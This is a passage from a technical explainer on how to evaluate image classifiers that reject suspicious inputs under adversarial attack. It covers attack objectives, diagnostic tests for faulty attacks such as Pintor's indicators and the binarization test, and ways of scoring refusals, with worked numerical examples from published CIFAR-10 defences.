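The formula suggests why. If H is −5 and the highest logit is 2, the extra class gets 12, so it wins and the input is rejected, as it should be. If the attack lowers the highest logit to −0.1, the extra class gets −0.6 and loses, so the objective counts the input as accepted even though H is still −5.

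They then used a switch. While the label was still correct, the attack raised the best wrong logit relative to the true one. Once the label was wrong, it climbed

max h_i(x′) over all classes i other than the true one.

Suppose the attack has made the classifier label a dog "cat", and the system accepts the image only if the cat detector's score is above 0. The cat detector gives the image −4 and the ship detector gives it −1. If the attack uses part of its budget to raise the ship detector's score to 2, the loss goes up by 3, but the system still rejects the image because the cat detector's score is still −4.

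One repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the current label. Tramèr and colleagues disliked this because the label may change from "cat" to "deer" during the search, which wastes the work on the cat detector. They chose a target class t in advance instead. Their attack climbs

z_t(x′) − max z_i(x′), over all i other than t,

until class t leads by a small margin κ, and then climbs h_t(x′). The margin keeps the label from changing back too easily. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

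The corrected attack also ran for longer than the 20 steps of PGD that Yin and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, so the drop in accuracy can't be credited to the loss alone. But when Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and added ten random restarts, accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which suggests that search time wasn't the main limit once the loss was corrected.

Yin and colleagues also proposed a version without a separate classifier, which takes the label from the detector with the highest score. Their attack on it again raised the highest wrong-class score. That score can rise without changing the label, for example if the true class's score goes from 3 to 5 while the highest wrong-class score goes from 1 to 3. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each class in turn, with a loss that compares the target detector with the others, and reduced this version's accuracy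 from 55% to 37%. They had initially expected the defence to withstand their attacks, because its design was simple and its evaluation looked sound.

### Treating rejection as another class

Some rejection rules allow a simpler objective. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence that compares an image with training images at three layers of the network. At each layer, a support vector machine gives the image a score for each class, which falls as the image moves away from that class's training examples. Another support vector machine combines these scores into one score s_k for each class k. The system treats rejection as class 0, with a constant score θ, and returns the class with the highest score. Sotgiu and colleagues set θ so that the system rejects 10% of untampered images.

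One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 already used an extra class for suspicious inputs, although its designers trained that class on adversarial examples.

An attack that merely avoids the true class may end up in class 0, so Sotgiu and colleagues exclude that class from the attacker's goals. Their attack maximises

max s_j(x′) − s_y(x′), over all j other than 0 and the true class y.

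Raising a wrong class's score helps it exceed both the true class's score and the rejection threshold, so the attacker doesn't need to choose λ.

The objective is still not fully consistent, because θ doesn't appear in it. Suppose θ is 0. If the true class scores −3 and the best wrong class scores −1, the objective is 2, but the system rejects the image because both scores are below θ. If the scores are 0.5 and 1 instead, the objective is 0.5, but the attack succeeds. Replacing s_y with the larger of s_y and θ would fix this, since the objective would then be positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

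*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) used the same objective to evaluate a faster version of the defence, which replaces the support vector machines with small networks that compare the image with far fewer reference points. On CIFAR-10, the number of reference points fell from 25,555 to 900, and accuracy on untampered images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%.

They also tested attacks that did not account for the defence. On handwritten digits, three of the four detectors became more accurate again at the largest budgets, because the larger budgets moved the images further from all the training data, where the detectors rejected them. The same happens in the worked example when an attack tries only to increase u.

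Even the attack that took account of rejection had trouble escaping rejected regions. The support vector machines' scores depend on terms of the form exp(−γr²), where r is the distance to a reference point. The slope of each term has magnitude 2γr · exp(−γr²), which at r = 3 is about 0.0007 for γ = 1 and 0.24 for γ = 0.1. A large γ therefore makes the scores nearly flat far from the training data. Crecchi and colleagues' attack stops when the objective barely changes, so it can stop there without finding a successful evasion.

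They dealt with this by computing gradients on a copy of the defence smoothed with a smaller γ. Sotgiu and colleagues had tried several step sizes at each update to escape such places but had not smoothed the defence in this way, so their results may overstate its robustness.

Both groups check for this problem by increasing the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. Successful evasions must exist when the perturbation is unlimited, so an attack that still fails is itself faulty. Pintor and colleagues recommend the same check for attacks stuck in flat regions.

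### What instability statistics add

With an instability test, R itself is often hard to compute or optimize. If the test adds random noise, R varies between runs on the same image. The attacker can average over the noise, but it matters when they do so.

Tramèr and colleagues saw this in two defences that use randomness to correct the label. ME-Net removes random pixels and reconstructs the image. PGD with one random mask per step left its accuracy at 35%, while averaging the gradient over 40 masks per step reduced it to 15%. Mixup Inference blends the input with randomly chosen images. Its designers ran several separate attacks and averaged their results, which left accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every attack step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

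The average of R can also be misleading. Suppose R is 5 on one run in four and −1 on the other three. Its average is 0.5, which looks like a pass, but the rule accepts the image only 25% of the time. A consistent objective would aim for a high probability of acceptance. The probability needed depends on whether the attacker can try again. If the rule rejects an image 90% of the time and draws fresh noise for each submission, 22 attempts give the attacker about a 90% chance of getting it through.

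Step counts are also hard to attack because they have no useful gradient. One remedy is to sample a wider area around the image. Tramèr and colleagues did this against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that deliberately makes the classifier's output discontinuous. At each step, they averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version.

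To do the same with a step count, the attacker would have to estimate the slope from the counts, and each count requires running an attack. Zhao and colleagues' fastest test on CIFAR-10 took about 65 steps for an untampered image, so measuring the count for 20,000 copies would take about 1.3 million steps for every update of the image.

The attacker can use less computation by replacing the count with a smooth quantity, such as the wrong class's remaining lead after a fixed number of steps, and differentiating through those steps. But if the defence's own attack uses only the signs of its gradients, a tiny change to the image almost never alters a sign. The derivative then treats the direction of each step as fixed and leaves out the changes of direction that can make the count jump.

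The replacement also has to rank images in roughly the same order as the count, or the loss becomes inconsistent. Hu and colleagues' four-part loss used one simulated step in place of as many as 1,000. Tramèr and colleagues' binary search avoided the problem by using only the detector's actual decisions to choose where to look next.

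## How can one tell that a failed attack ignored the rejection rule?

When an attack finds no successful evasion, there may be none within the budget, or the attack may have missed one. Suppose an attack on 100 images changes the label of 96, and the rejection rule refuses 95 of those, a detection rate of 99%. An attack that ignores the rejection rule could produce this result against a weak detector, but so could a strong adaptive attack against a detector that works. Telling them apart requires examining the attack itself.

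One way to tell is to look for warning signs in the attack's run, as Pintor and colleagues do. Another is to build a modified defence that is certain to contain an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds one, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) do in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*.

### Warning signs in the attack's own run

Pintor and colleagues describe six ways a gradient attack can fail. For each, they define an indicator, a check that is either active or inactive on a given image.

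| Failure | The indicator is active when | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradients | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | EOT |
| Faulty attack code | The last point fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best point found |
| Stopping too early | The loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
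| Attack on an incomplete model | The result fools the model that the attack targeted, but no point along the way fools the full defence | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Search stuck in a bad region | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For the fourth indicator, the tester records the lowest loss reached so far at each step, since Pintor and colleagues write every attack as one that lowers a loss. If the lowest loss falls from 10 to 2 over the whole run, and from 2.4 to 2 in the last ten steps, those ten steps account for 0.4 of the total drop of 8, or 5%. The indicator is active at 1% or more, so this attack needs to run for longer.

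The tester first checks a few images for missing and noisy gradients, because either fault makes a full run pointless. After the full run, the tester does the third, fourth and fifth checks, fixes any faults found, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these faults is present, the tester removes the perturbation budget and tries again on a small sample.

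### When the attack targets only part of the defence

The fifth indicator is designed to catch unaware attacks. It distinguishes the target, which is the complete defence, from the surrogate, which is the model used to compute the attack's loss. For an unaware attack on a rejecting classifier, the target is the classifier f together with the rejection rule r, and the surrogate is f alone.

Let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the points the attack visits and x* the one it returns. The indicator is active if both of these conditions hold:

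- x* fools the surrogate, so f(x*) ≠ y;
- no xₜ is a successful evasion of the target, so r refuses every visited point that f gets wrong.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the unaware attack raised only u, and the rule rejected every point that fooled the classifier, so the indicator would be active. If the rule had accepted one of those points, the attack would have found a successful evasion and discarded it, which is the third failure in the table.

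An attack can take the rejection rule into account and still fail, as the weighted sum with λ = 2 did when it ended at (−1, 1). The fifth indicator is not active, because the classifier labels that point correctly. The sixth indicator is active, because with no limit on the change the attack would only push u further down.

If the fifth indicator is active for 90 of 100 images, the attack fooled the classifier on all 90 and was stopped only by a component that its loss left out. The evaluation then provides almost no evidence about how well that component would resist an attacker who targets it.

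The indicator can miss attacks that almost ignore the rejection rule. Once the loss contains any term for the rule, the surrogate and the target are formally the same model, so the indicator cannot be active, even if the term's weight is so small that it hardly affects the search. Counting every result that fools f and is refused by r, whatever the loss contains, would not solve this. A good adaptive attack on a sound detector also produces many such results, because it may fool the classifier first and then fail to get past the rule. The count shows which component stopped the attack, but the tester has to read the loss to find out whether the search was aimed at getting past that component.

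The fifth indicator stays inactive when an attack can't fool even the classifier without its rejection rule. If the search is poor, the indicator can therefore stay inactive even though the attack's loss leaves out the rule. Faults in the search have to be fixed before an inactive indicator is reassuring.

### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to published defences, using 100 test images for each. Two of the defences reject inputs. One is a component of Hu and colleagues' two-sided detector, and the other is Sotgiu and colleagues' Deep Neural Rejection.

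| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Main warnings | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component of the two-sided detector | 77% | Stopped too early on 74% of images; failed without a limit on 8 of 10 | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | Stopped too early on every image; failed without a limit on 10 of 10 | 3% |

The indicator for incomplete models was active on at most 6% of images for the first defence and on none for the second. The large drops in accuracy therefore came mainly from fixing the attack's search. For Deep Neural Rejection, Pintor and colleagues found that the attack had used raw gradients and sometimes got trapped in the rejection class. They reran the attack for more steps with a loss that avoids that class.

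They also ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses. On Deep Neural Rejection, accuracy fell to 2% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 20% with the second loss. The second loss divides one difference between class scores by another. Far from the training data, the defence gives every class nearly the same score, so the denominator is close to zero. An attack that sets its own step size can therefore still be badly suited to a rejecting classifier.

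The clearest example of an attack on an incomplete model involves a defence that doesn't reject anything. Das and colleagues proposed compressing each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Pintor and colleagues combined this with a second component that makes gradients misleading. They attacked the network without the compression, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Three such attacks left accuracy between 51% and 74%, and the indicator was active on 62% to 85% of images. When they used BPDA to include both components in the attack, and aimed for confident wrong answers, accuracy dropped to 1%.

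An attacker can leave out a rejection rule in the same way. They drop it from the loss because it is awkward to differentiate, and hope the resulting inputs will pass it anyway.

Not every warning led to a repair. Both versions of AutoPGD left accuracy at 90% on a defence by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, which is designed to reject inputs the classifier labels with low confidence. Both also failed on all ten images when there was no limit on how much the images could be changed, so they had missed solutions that must exist. Five other robust models, none of which rejects inputs, produced the same warning on two to five images out of ten.

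Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But they didn't follow up with a stronger attack on any of them, so it is unclear how far accuracy would fall. An attack can fail to find a distant solution and still be good at finding nearby ones. No indicator was active in their two control cases, an undefended network with an accuracy under attack of 0% and an adversarially trained one with 48%.

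An evaluation with no active indicators can also be wrong. The indicators cover six known faults, and Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can reveal bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators describe what happened during one run. Zimmermann and colleagues instead test the attack on a problem with a known solution. Their binarization test replaces the classifier's usual classes with just two and ensures that at least one point within the perturbation budget belongs to the wrong one. If an attack can't find an adversarial example there, its failure to find one against the original defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

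The test builds a separate two-class network for each untampered image x:

1. The tester draws random inner points, whose distance from x is clearly less than ε, and adds x itself to them.
2. The tester draws one or more boundary points, whose distance from x is exactly ε. (This is the edge of the perturbation budget, not the classifier's decision boundary.)
3. All these points pass through the original network except for its last layer. The result for each point is a list of numbers called its features.
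4. The tester discards the last layer and trains a new one to label the inner points 0 and the boundary points 1.
5. If the new layer gets every one of these points right, the two-class network is ready. Otherwise the tester skips the image.
6. The original attack, with its original settings, starts from x and looks for a point within the budget that the new network labels 1.

The boundary point is an adversarial example by construction, because it lies within the budget and has a different label from x. The attacker may return any other point within the budget that the network labels 1. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

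The experiments used 512 CIFAR-10 images, usually with 999 inner points and one boundary point per image. With a budget of 8/255, the boundary point changes every pixel value by the full eight brightness steps, up or down at random. The inner points stay at least 5% below that limit, so they change no value by more than 7.6 steps.

One new layer can usually separate a single boundary point from a thousand inner points. The layer computes a weighted sum of the features, which can separate them unless the boundary point's features are a weighted average of the inner points' features. This is unlikely when there are hundreds of features and the boundary point is at a corner of the budget.

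All layers before the last stay the same, so the two-class network keeps most of the properties that might obstruct an attack. If the original network produces useless gradients because of random noise or a discontinuous layer, the new one does too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover a similar range to the original network's, since some weak attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small.

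The test helped reveal a fault in the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, which doesn't reject inputs and which nobody had broken before. The original attack scored 0.04 on the test, so it missed the planted flaw on 96% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues then read the evaluation code and found that it hadn't frozen the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values using running averages, so the network was changing while the attack ran. With the layers frozen and 75 steps of PGD instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the original defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

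### Is the planted example too easy to find?

A high score means little if almost any change within the budget would fool the two-class network. Zimmermann and colleagues measure this by trying 400 random points for each image, half from inside the budget and half from its corners. This random attack succeeds on an image if the network mislabels at least one of its points. A score of 0.97 is informative if the random attack succeeds on 5% of images, but nearly uninformative if it succeeds on 90%.

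The random attack can succeed often even when wrongly labelled points fill only a tiny part of the budget. If each random point has a probability q of getting the wrong label, the chance that at least one of 400 does is 1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰⁰, which is 33% for q = 0.1% and 75% for q = 0.35%.

The tester can make the problem harder by training on more inner points, so that the new network labels more of the region within the budget as 0. Adding boundary points makes the problem easier. The tester can also move the network's decision boundary towards the planted point, which shrinks the region where the network is wrong.

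Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrate this last adjustment on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. Three attacks had reduced that defence's accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the decision boundary moved closer to the planted point, the scores of the two weaker attacks and the random attack fell, while the strongest attack still scored 1.0. At a suitable difficulty, the test could therefore distinguish the strongest attack from the other two.

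But an adequate attack may fail the test if the planted flaw is harder to find than the adversarial examples in the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The tester then compares the attack's score with the random attack's score at that difficulty. If no version gives a nearly perfect score, or if the random attack does about as well, the attack has failed the test.

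### Two tests for a rejecting classifier

In what Zimmermann and colleagues call the regular test, the tester redraws each boundary point until the rejection rule accepts it, so that the planted point is a successful evasion. The tester leaves the rule unchanged, because retraining a detector for the new problem could be a separate research project.

Some attacks, such as logit matching, also need an ordinary-looking image from another class to imitate. A two-class network built around one image has no such images, so the tester adds reference points from outside the budget. These have the same label as the boundary points, and the rule must accept them too. In the experiments, the reference points were 1.75 times as far from x as the budget allows, or 14 brightness steps for a budget of 8.

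An attack that ignores the rejection rule may still pass the regular test. The detector's designers tuned it for the original classes, so it may reject almost nothing on the two-class problem, and the attack then only has to fool the classifier.

The inverted test closes the loophole by reversing the rule's decisions. The tester plants a boundary point that the rule rejects, and the attack has to find a point that the network misclassifies and the rule rejects. No real attacker would want this, but it shows whether the attack can steer the rule's decision.

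The scores below are invented. In this example, both tests use the same two-class network, and each attack fools it on all 100 images.

| Attack | Regular test | Inverted test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware, and the rule refuses 4 of its 100 results | 0.96 | 0.04 | Fails |
| Unaware, and the rule refuses 70 of its 100 results | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fails |
| Adaptive | 0.98 | 0.97 | Passes |

An attack that ignores the rejection rule returns the same 100 images in both tests, because its loss doesn't depend on the rule. Each image counts in the regular test if the defence accepts it and in the inverted test if the defence rejects it. The two scores can't add up to more than 1, so they can't both reach 0.95. An adaptive attack doesn't have this limit, because it searches for different images when the rule is inverted.

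The second row shows that an unaware attack may do worse on the regular test than on the inverted one. How often the rule happens to reject the attack's results determines which test exposes it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore require the attack to pass both tests, and they report the lower score.

### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the binarization test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

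Three of the thirteen defences use detectors, and the original evaluations of all three failed. Each detector had a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Original evaluation | Later, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | Failed | Passed |
| Honeypot defence | Failed | Failed, but broke the defence |
| ML-LOO | Failed, with 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one | Passed, with 0.99 |

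ML-LOO, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, checks the classifier's internal activations for signs of tampering. Zimmermann and colleagues, the first to re-evaluate it independently, found that the original attack ignored the detector and targeted only the classifier. The two scores add up to 0.89, roughly as expected if an attack unaware of the detector fools the two-class network on about nine images in ten.

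They replaced it with a version of PGD that raises the classifier's loss and also makes the image's features resemble those of an untampered image, so that the image is harder to detect. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12%. The test had correctly indicated that the 99% depended on an attack that was not designed to avoid detection.

The later attack on the log-odds test was Tramèr and colleagues' logit matching. The honeypot result is harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a more powerful attack on that defence may not have been found yet. But Bryniarski and colleagues had reported that their orthogonal attack succeeded every time at the same budget of 0.01 and the same false positive rate, so no attack could do better at that setting. The planted flaw may have been harder to find than the real ones.

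### What a pass or a failure proves

If an attack fails the binarization test, its results give no reason to believe that the defence is robust, though it may be. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error invalidates the proof, but the theorem may still be true. To show that a defence is broken, one has to evade the original defence, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for ML-LOO.

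An attack can fail the test and still be strong enough to break the defence. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann and colleagues report that four of the stronger attacks failed, including the one on the honeypot defence, although all four greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. Only seven of the eleven defences whose original evaluations failed have a later attack that passed, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that the stronger attacks all pass.

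A sound evaluation must pass the binarization test, but a faulty one can pass too, as two of the thirteen original evaluations did. In one, on a defence by Sen and colleagues, the attack moved each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this fault because its two-class network always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, on a defence by Zhang and Wang, the planted flaw was so easy to find that the random attack succeeded on more than 75% of images even after the number of inner points had gone up to 9,999.

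All thirteen defences were much weaker than their designers had reported, so the results can't show how the test performs on a sound evaluation of a robust defence.

Zimmermann and colleagues treat passing both tests as a sign that an attack properly accounts for the detector. This is probably true in most cases, but the argument about the two scores assumed a single two-class network, and in practice each test has its own planted point and its own trained last layer. Suppose the network is wrong only in a small region around the planted point, and the rule treats all of that region the same way, accepting it in the regular test and rejecting it in the inverted test. An attack that ignores the rule would pass both tests if it found the region each time.

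The test also needs adapting to each defence. Zimmermann and colleagues designed it for networks whose last layer computes a weighted sum, and advise designers of other defences to develop their own versions. A classifier that compares the input with stored examples would need a two-class version of that comparison. There may be no workable version of the test for a classifier that models how the images in each class are generated.

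If an instability test uses random noise, the rule may accept the planted point on one run and reject it on the next. If the rule accepts the point 80% of the time, an attack that finds it on every image would still fail the regular test, because it would score about 0.80, below the required 0.95. The tester can reduce this problem by planting only points that the rule accepts on nearly all of many runs, and by also judging the attack over repeated runs.

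## How should a rejecting classifier be scored under attack?

Once an attack has passed these checks, the tester must still score the results. Suppose the tester attacks 1,000 images, and the classifier rejects 500 of the resulting images, accepts 400 with a wrong label and accepts 100 with the right one. The tester could report four very different headline figures from these counts.

| Score | Calculation | Result | What it measures | How a defender can inflate it |
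|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful evasion | 400 / 1,000 | 40% | How often the attacker gets a wrong answer accepted | Refuse everything, which gives 0% |
| Refused or right | (500 + 100) / 1,000 | 60% | How often the attacker fails to do so | Refuse everything, which gives 100% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 100 / 500 | 20% | How far a user can trust an answer given under attack | Refuse all but a few easy images |
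| Correct answers | 100 / 1,000 | 10% | How often the system still does its job under attack | Refuse nothing |

The last score is the only one of the four that gives no credit for refusing an image, even when refusing prevents a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier would have labelled 480 of the 500 refused images wrongly and 20 correctly. Removing the rejection rule then raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 12%, but also raises the share of successful evasions from 40% to 88%.

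With the same numbers, the attack fools the classifier on 880 images and the rule refuses 480 of those, so the detection rate is 55%. That rate is of little use for judging security unless the reader also knows how often the attack fools the classifier. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) combines the two by multiplying the share of images that fool the classifier by the share of those that the detector misses. Here that is 88% × 45%, or about 40%, as before. If the attack fooled a more robust classifier on only 100 images, the same detection rate would mean that about 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

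Tramèr's definition of robustness also counts refusing an untampered image as a failure, so a system that refuses everything scores 0%. Suppose the system refuses 50 of the 1,000 original images, and the attack succeeded on 20 of those. Those 20 already count as failures, so the refusals add 30 more and the score falls from 60% to 57%.

Accuracy on accepted inputs also depends on what the attack returns when it fails. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets the threshold so that the system refuses at most 5% of correctly classified examples. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on accepted inputs was between 54% and 59% under 100 steps of PGD, depending on how the network was trained. Under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, it was 84%. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and the network still classified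 49% of the images correctly without refusals. Nearly half of the images counted as attacked were therefore probably unmodified, and accepting those and labelling them correctly raises the system's score however it handles the rest.

### Setting the threshold before the attack

An evaluation has to fix the rejection threshold before running the attack, because an attacker responds to the threshold a deployed system already has. Suppose the rule rejects inputs with an instability statistic above 0.50, and the attack produces wrongly labelled images that score 0.45. A tester who then lowers the threshold to 0.40 can report that the rule detects all of them. But an attacker facing a threshold of 0.40 would have aimed for 0.35, so the tester has to run a new attack after any change to the threshold.

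The tester should choose the threshold using untampered images that played no part in building the detector, because a detector may give unusually low scores to images it was fitted to. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, divide their untampered data into three parts. They use one part to train the detector's components, another to put its two scores on a common scale, and the last to set the threshold. With n images in the last part and a target false positive rate of α, they rank the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

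k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score, and nine images score higher. A new untampered image is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 places before, between and after the ranked scores. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the rule refuses the new image with a probability of 1%. The calculation assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. A different camera or bad weather could raise the false positive rate without any attack.

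Researchers also differ in which refusals they count. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) use 1,000 separate images to set thresholds so that the system refuses 5% of the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets 90% of untampered images right and the system also refuses half of the rest, it refuses 9.5% of all untampered images, almost twice what a reader might expect from a detection rate quoted "at 5%".

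### What an area under the curve leaves out

The AUC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a defender has to choose one, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently there. Suppose detector A scores 90% of adversarial examples above every untampered image, and the other 10% below every untampered image. Detector B scores every adversarial example above 90% of untampered images and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A detects 90% of the adversarial examples and B detects none.

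Reporting the detection rate at a stated false positive rate solves this problem, but both measures still describe how the detector handles one particular set of adversarial examples, and an adaptive attacker isn't limited to that set. Bryniarski and colleagues showed this for the honeypot defence. Its detector had an AUC of 0.994 on examples from a simple single-step attack. Their orthogonal attack, with a budget of about 8/255, succeeded 92% of the time even at a false positive rate of 50%, where the system rejects half of all legitimate inputs.

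Tramèr shows what a reader can work out from a pair of error rates but not from an AUC alone. The share of images on which a rejecting classifier fails is at most

false positive rate + share of adversarial examples missed + ordinary error rate.

For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these are 20%, 19% and 5%, so the claimed robustness is at least 56%. It may be higher because the sum can count the same image more than once. However, the 19% came from one adaptive attack, and Tramèr considers it highly unlikely that this attack was close to the worst case. A better attack that got more examples past the detector would lower the 56%.

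### Taking the worst attack for each image

An evaluation usually includes several attacks, and a real attacker can use whichever one works on the image at hand. Suppose three attacks on the same 1,000 images give these results:

| Attack | Images on which it succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 400 | 40% |
| B | 301 to 600 | 30% |
| C | 551 to 700 | 15% |

Across the 1,000 images, the attacks have an average success rate of 28%, and the best single attack succeeds on 40% of images. But at least one attack succeeds on each of the first 700 images, so the attacker's success rate is 70%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this method of counting every image on which at least one attack succeeds. It also prevents inconclusive comparisons in which one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B.

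A tester must not combine partial successes from different attacks on a rejecting classifier. If the classifier mislabels attack A's input but rejects it, and accepts attack B's input but labels it correctly, neither attack has succeeded.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image result. Chen and colleagues found this for their own CIFAR-10 defence, where robustness was 57.4% under the strongest single attack and 56.7% when they combined all attacks image by image. But it can be hard to know in advance which attack will be strongest. Chen and colleagues also ran three attacks designed to trigger refusals on two networks trained on handwritten digits, both using the same rejection rule. One attack was the weakest on the first network, leaving 65.8% of images unharmed, and the strongest on the second, leaving 0.4%.

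The defence by Stutz, Hein and Schiele also scored lower against a wider set of attacks. Its accuracy had stayed at 90% in Pintor and colleagues' tests, but Chen and colleagues combined several attacks and found a robustness of only 28% on CIFAR-10. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues trained their own copy of the network.

### When the attacker wants a refusal

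Counting a refusal as a success for the defender means assuming that the attacker wants a wrong answer. An attacker may instead want to stop the system from working. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to classify a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to react properly, and a person may have to take over.

This attacker only needs an x′ that is within the budget and is refused, r(x′) = refuse. In the example of 1,000 images, the system refused 500 even though the attack was designed to avoid refusals. An attack designed to cause them would probably cause more, so 50% is a lower limit on the share of images this attacker could get refused. One of Chen and colleagues' attacks causes refusals by making the classifier's highest class probability as low as possible, because rejection rules tend to refuse inputs when no class has a high probability.

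Tramèr's score penalises refusals only on untampered images, so even a system that refuses barely changed images can score well. Chen and colleagues tested Stutz's defence on handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 102 brightness steps. The system refused 1.8% of untampered images, and its robustness by Tramèr's definition was 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the images, they found a change of at most 0.02 per pixel, about five brightness steps, that made the system refuse. The digit would look almost the same to a person, and a good classifier should still recognise it.

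### Charging more for refusing small changes

Chen and colleagues therefore give each refusal a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the change, r = ‖x′ − x‖. They call this stratified rejection. The cost ℓ(r) may stay level or fall as r grows, but never rise. They use two versions:

- the step loss, ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise;
- the ramp loss, ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

The step loss gives the full penalty for refusing an input changed by less than a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget, and no penalty for refusing one changed by more. The ramp loss falls gradually as the change grows, and a larger t makes it fall faster. With a budget of eight brightness steps and t = 1, the penalty is 0.75 for refusing an input changed by two steps and 0.25 for one changed by six. With t = 2, the penalties are 0.56 and 0.06.

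The attacker then picks the most costly input within the budget for each image. The total robust loss is the average of these worst cases:

L = E[ max c(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ],

where E is the average over images, and c(x′) is

- 1 if the system accepts x′ and labels it wrongly;
- ℓ(‖x′ − x‖) if the system refuses x′;
- 0 if the system accepts x′ and labels it correctly.

As an example, three images are scored using the ramp loss with t = 1. The first has a successful evasion, so its loss is 1. The other two have none, but the system refuses some altered versions of them. The smallest change it refuses is two brightness steps for the second image, which gives a loss of 0.75, and six steps for the third, which gives 0.25. The total robust loss is the average, 0.67. If refusing altered images added no loss, it would be 0.33.

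The right cost function depends on the application, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which a reader can calculate the loss for many cost functions. For each fraction α between 0 and 1, let s(α) be the share of images for which at least one of these is true:

- the system refuses or mislabels some input within αε of the original;
- a successful evasion exists within the full budget ε.

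At α = 0, this is the failure rate by Tramèr's definition. At α = 1, every refusal within the budget counts as an error, as in an ordinary robustness test. The total robust loss is s(α₀) for the step loss, and

L = t · ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα

for the ramp loss. In the example with three images, s is 1/3 up to α = 0.25, then 2/3 up to 0.75, then 1. The area under this curve is 0.67, which matches the direct calculation.

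Counting refusals as errors can erase a defence's apparent advantage. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.4, Stutz's defence had a loss of 0.245 when the only refusals counted as errors were those of untampered images, while four other existing defences had a loss of 1. When refusals of images changed by up to 0.02 also counted, the loss of Stutz's defence rose to 0.994.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the defence's loss rose from 0.723 to 1 when Chen and colleagues penalised it for rejecting images changed by up to 5% of the budget. Five percent of the budget is 0.4 of a brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't store because its values are whole numbers. The result therefore matters only if an attacker can feed finer values directly to the network. The changes to the handwritten digits don't have this limitation.

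The choice of cost function can also change which defence scores better. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, a version of Chen and colleagues' defence beat the best existing one under the step loss with α₀ = 0.1 (0.040 against 0.061), but lost under the ramp loss with t = 2 (0.133 against 0.075). Their defence rejects many inputs with large changes, and only the ramp loss penalises those rejections.

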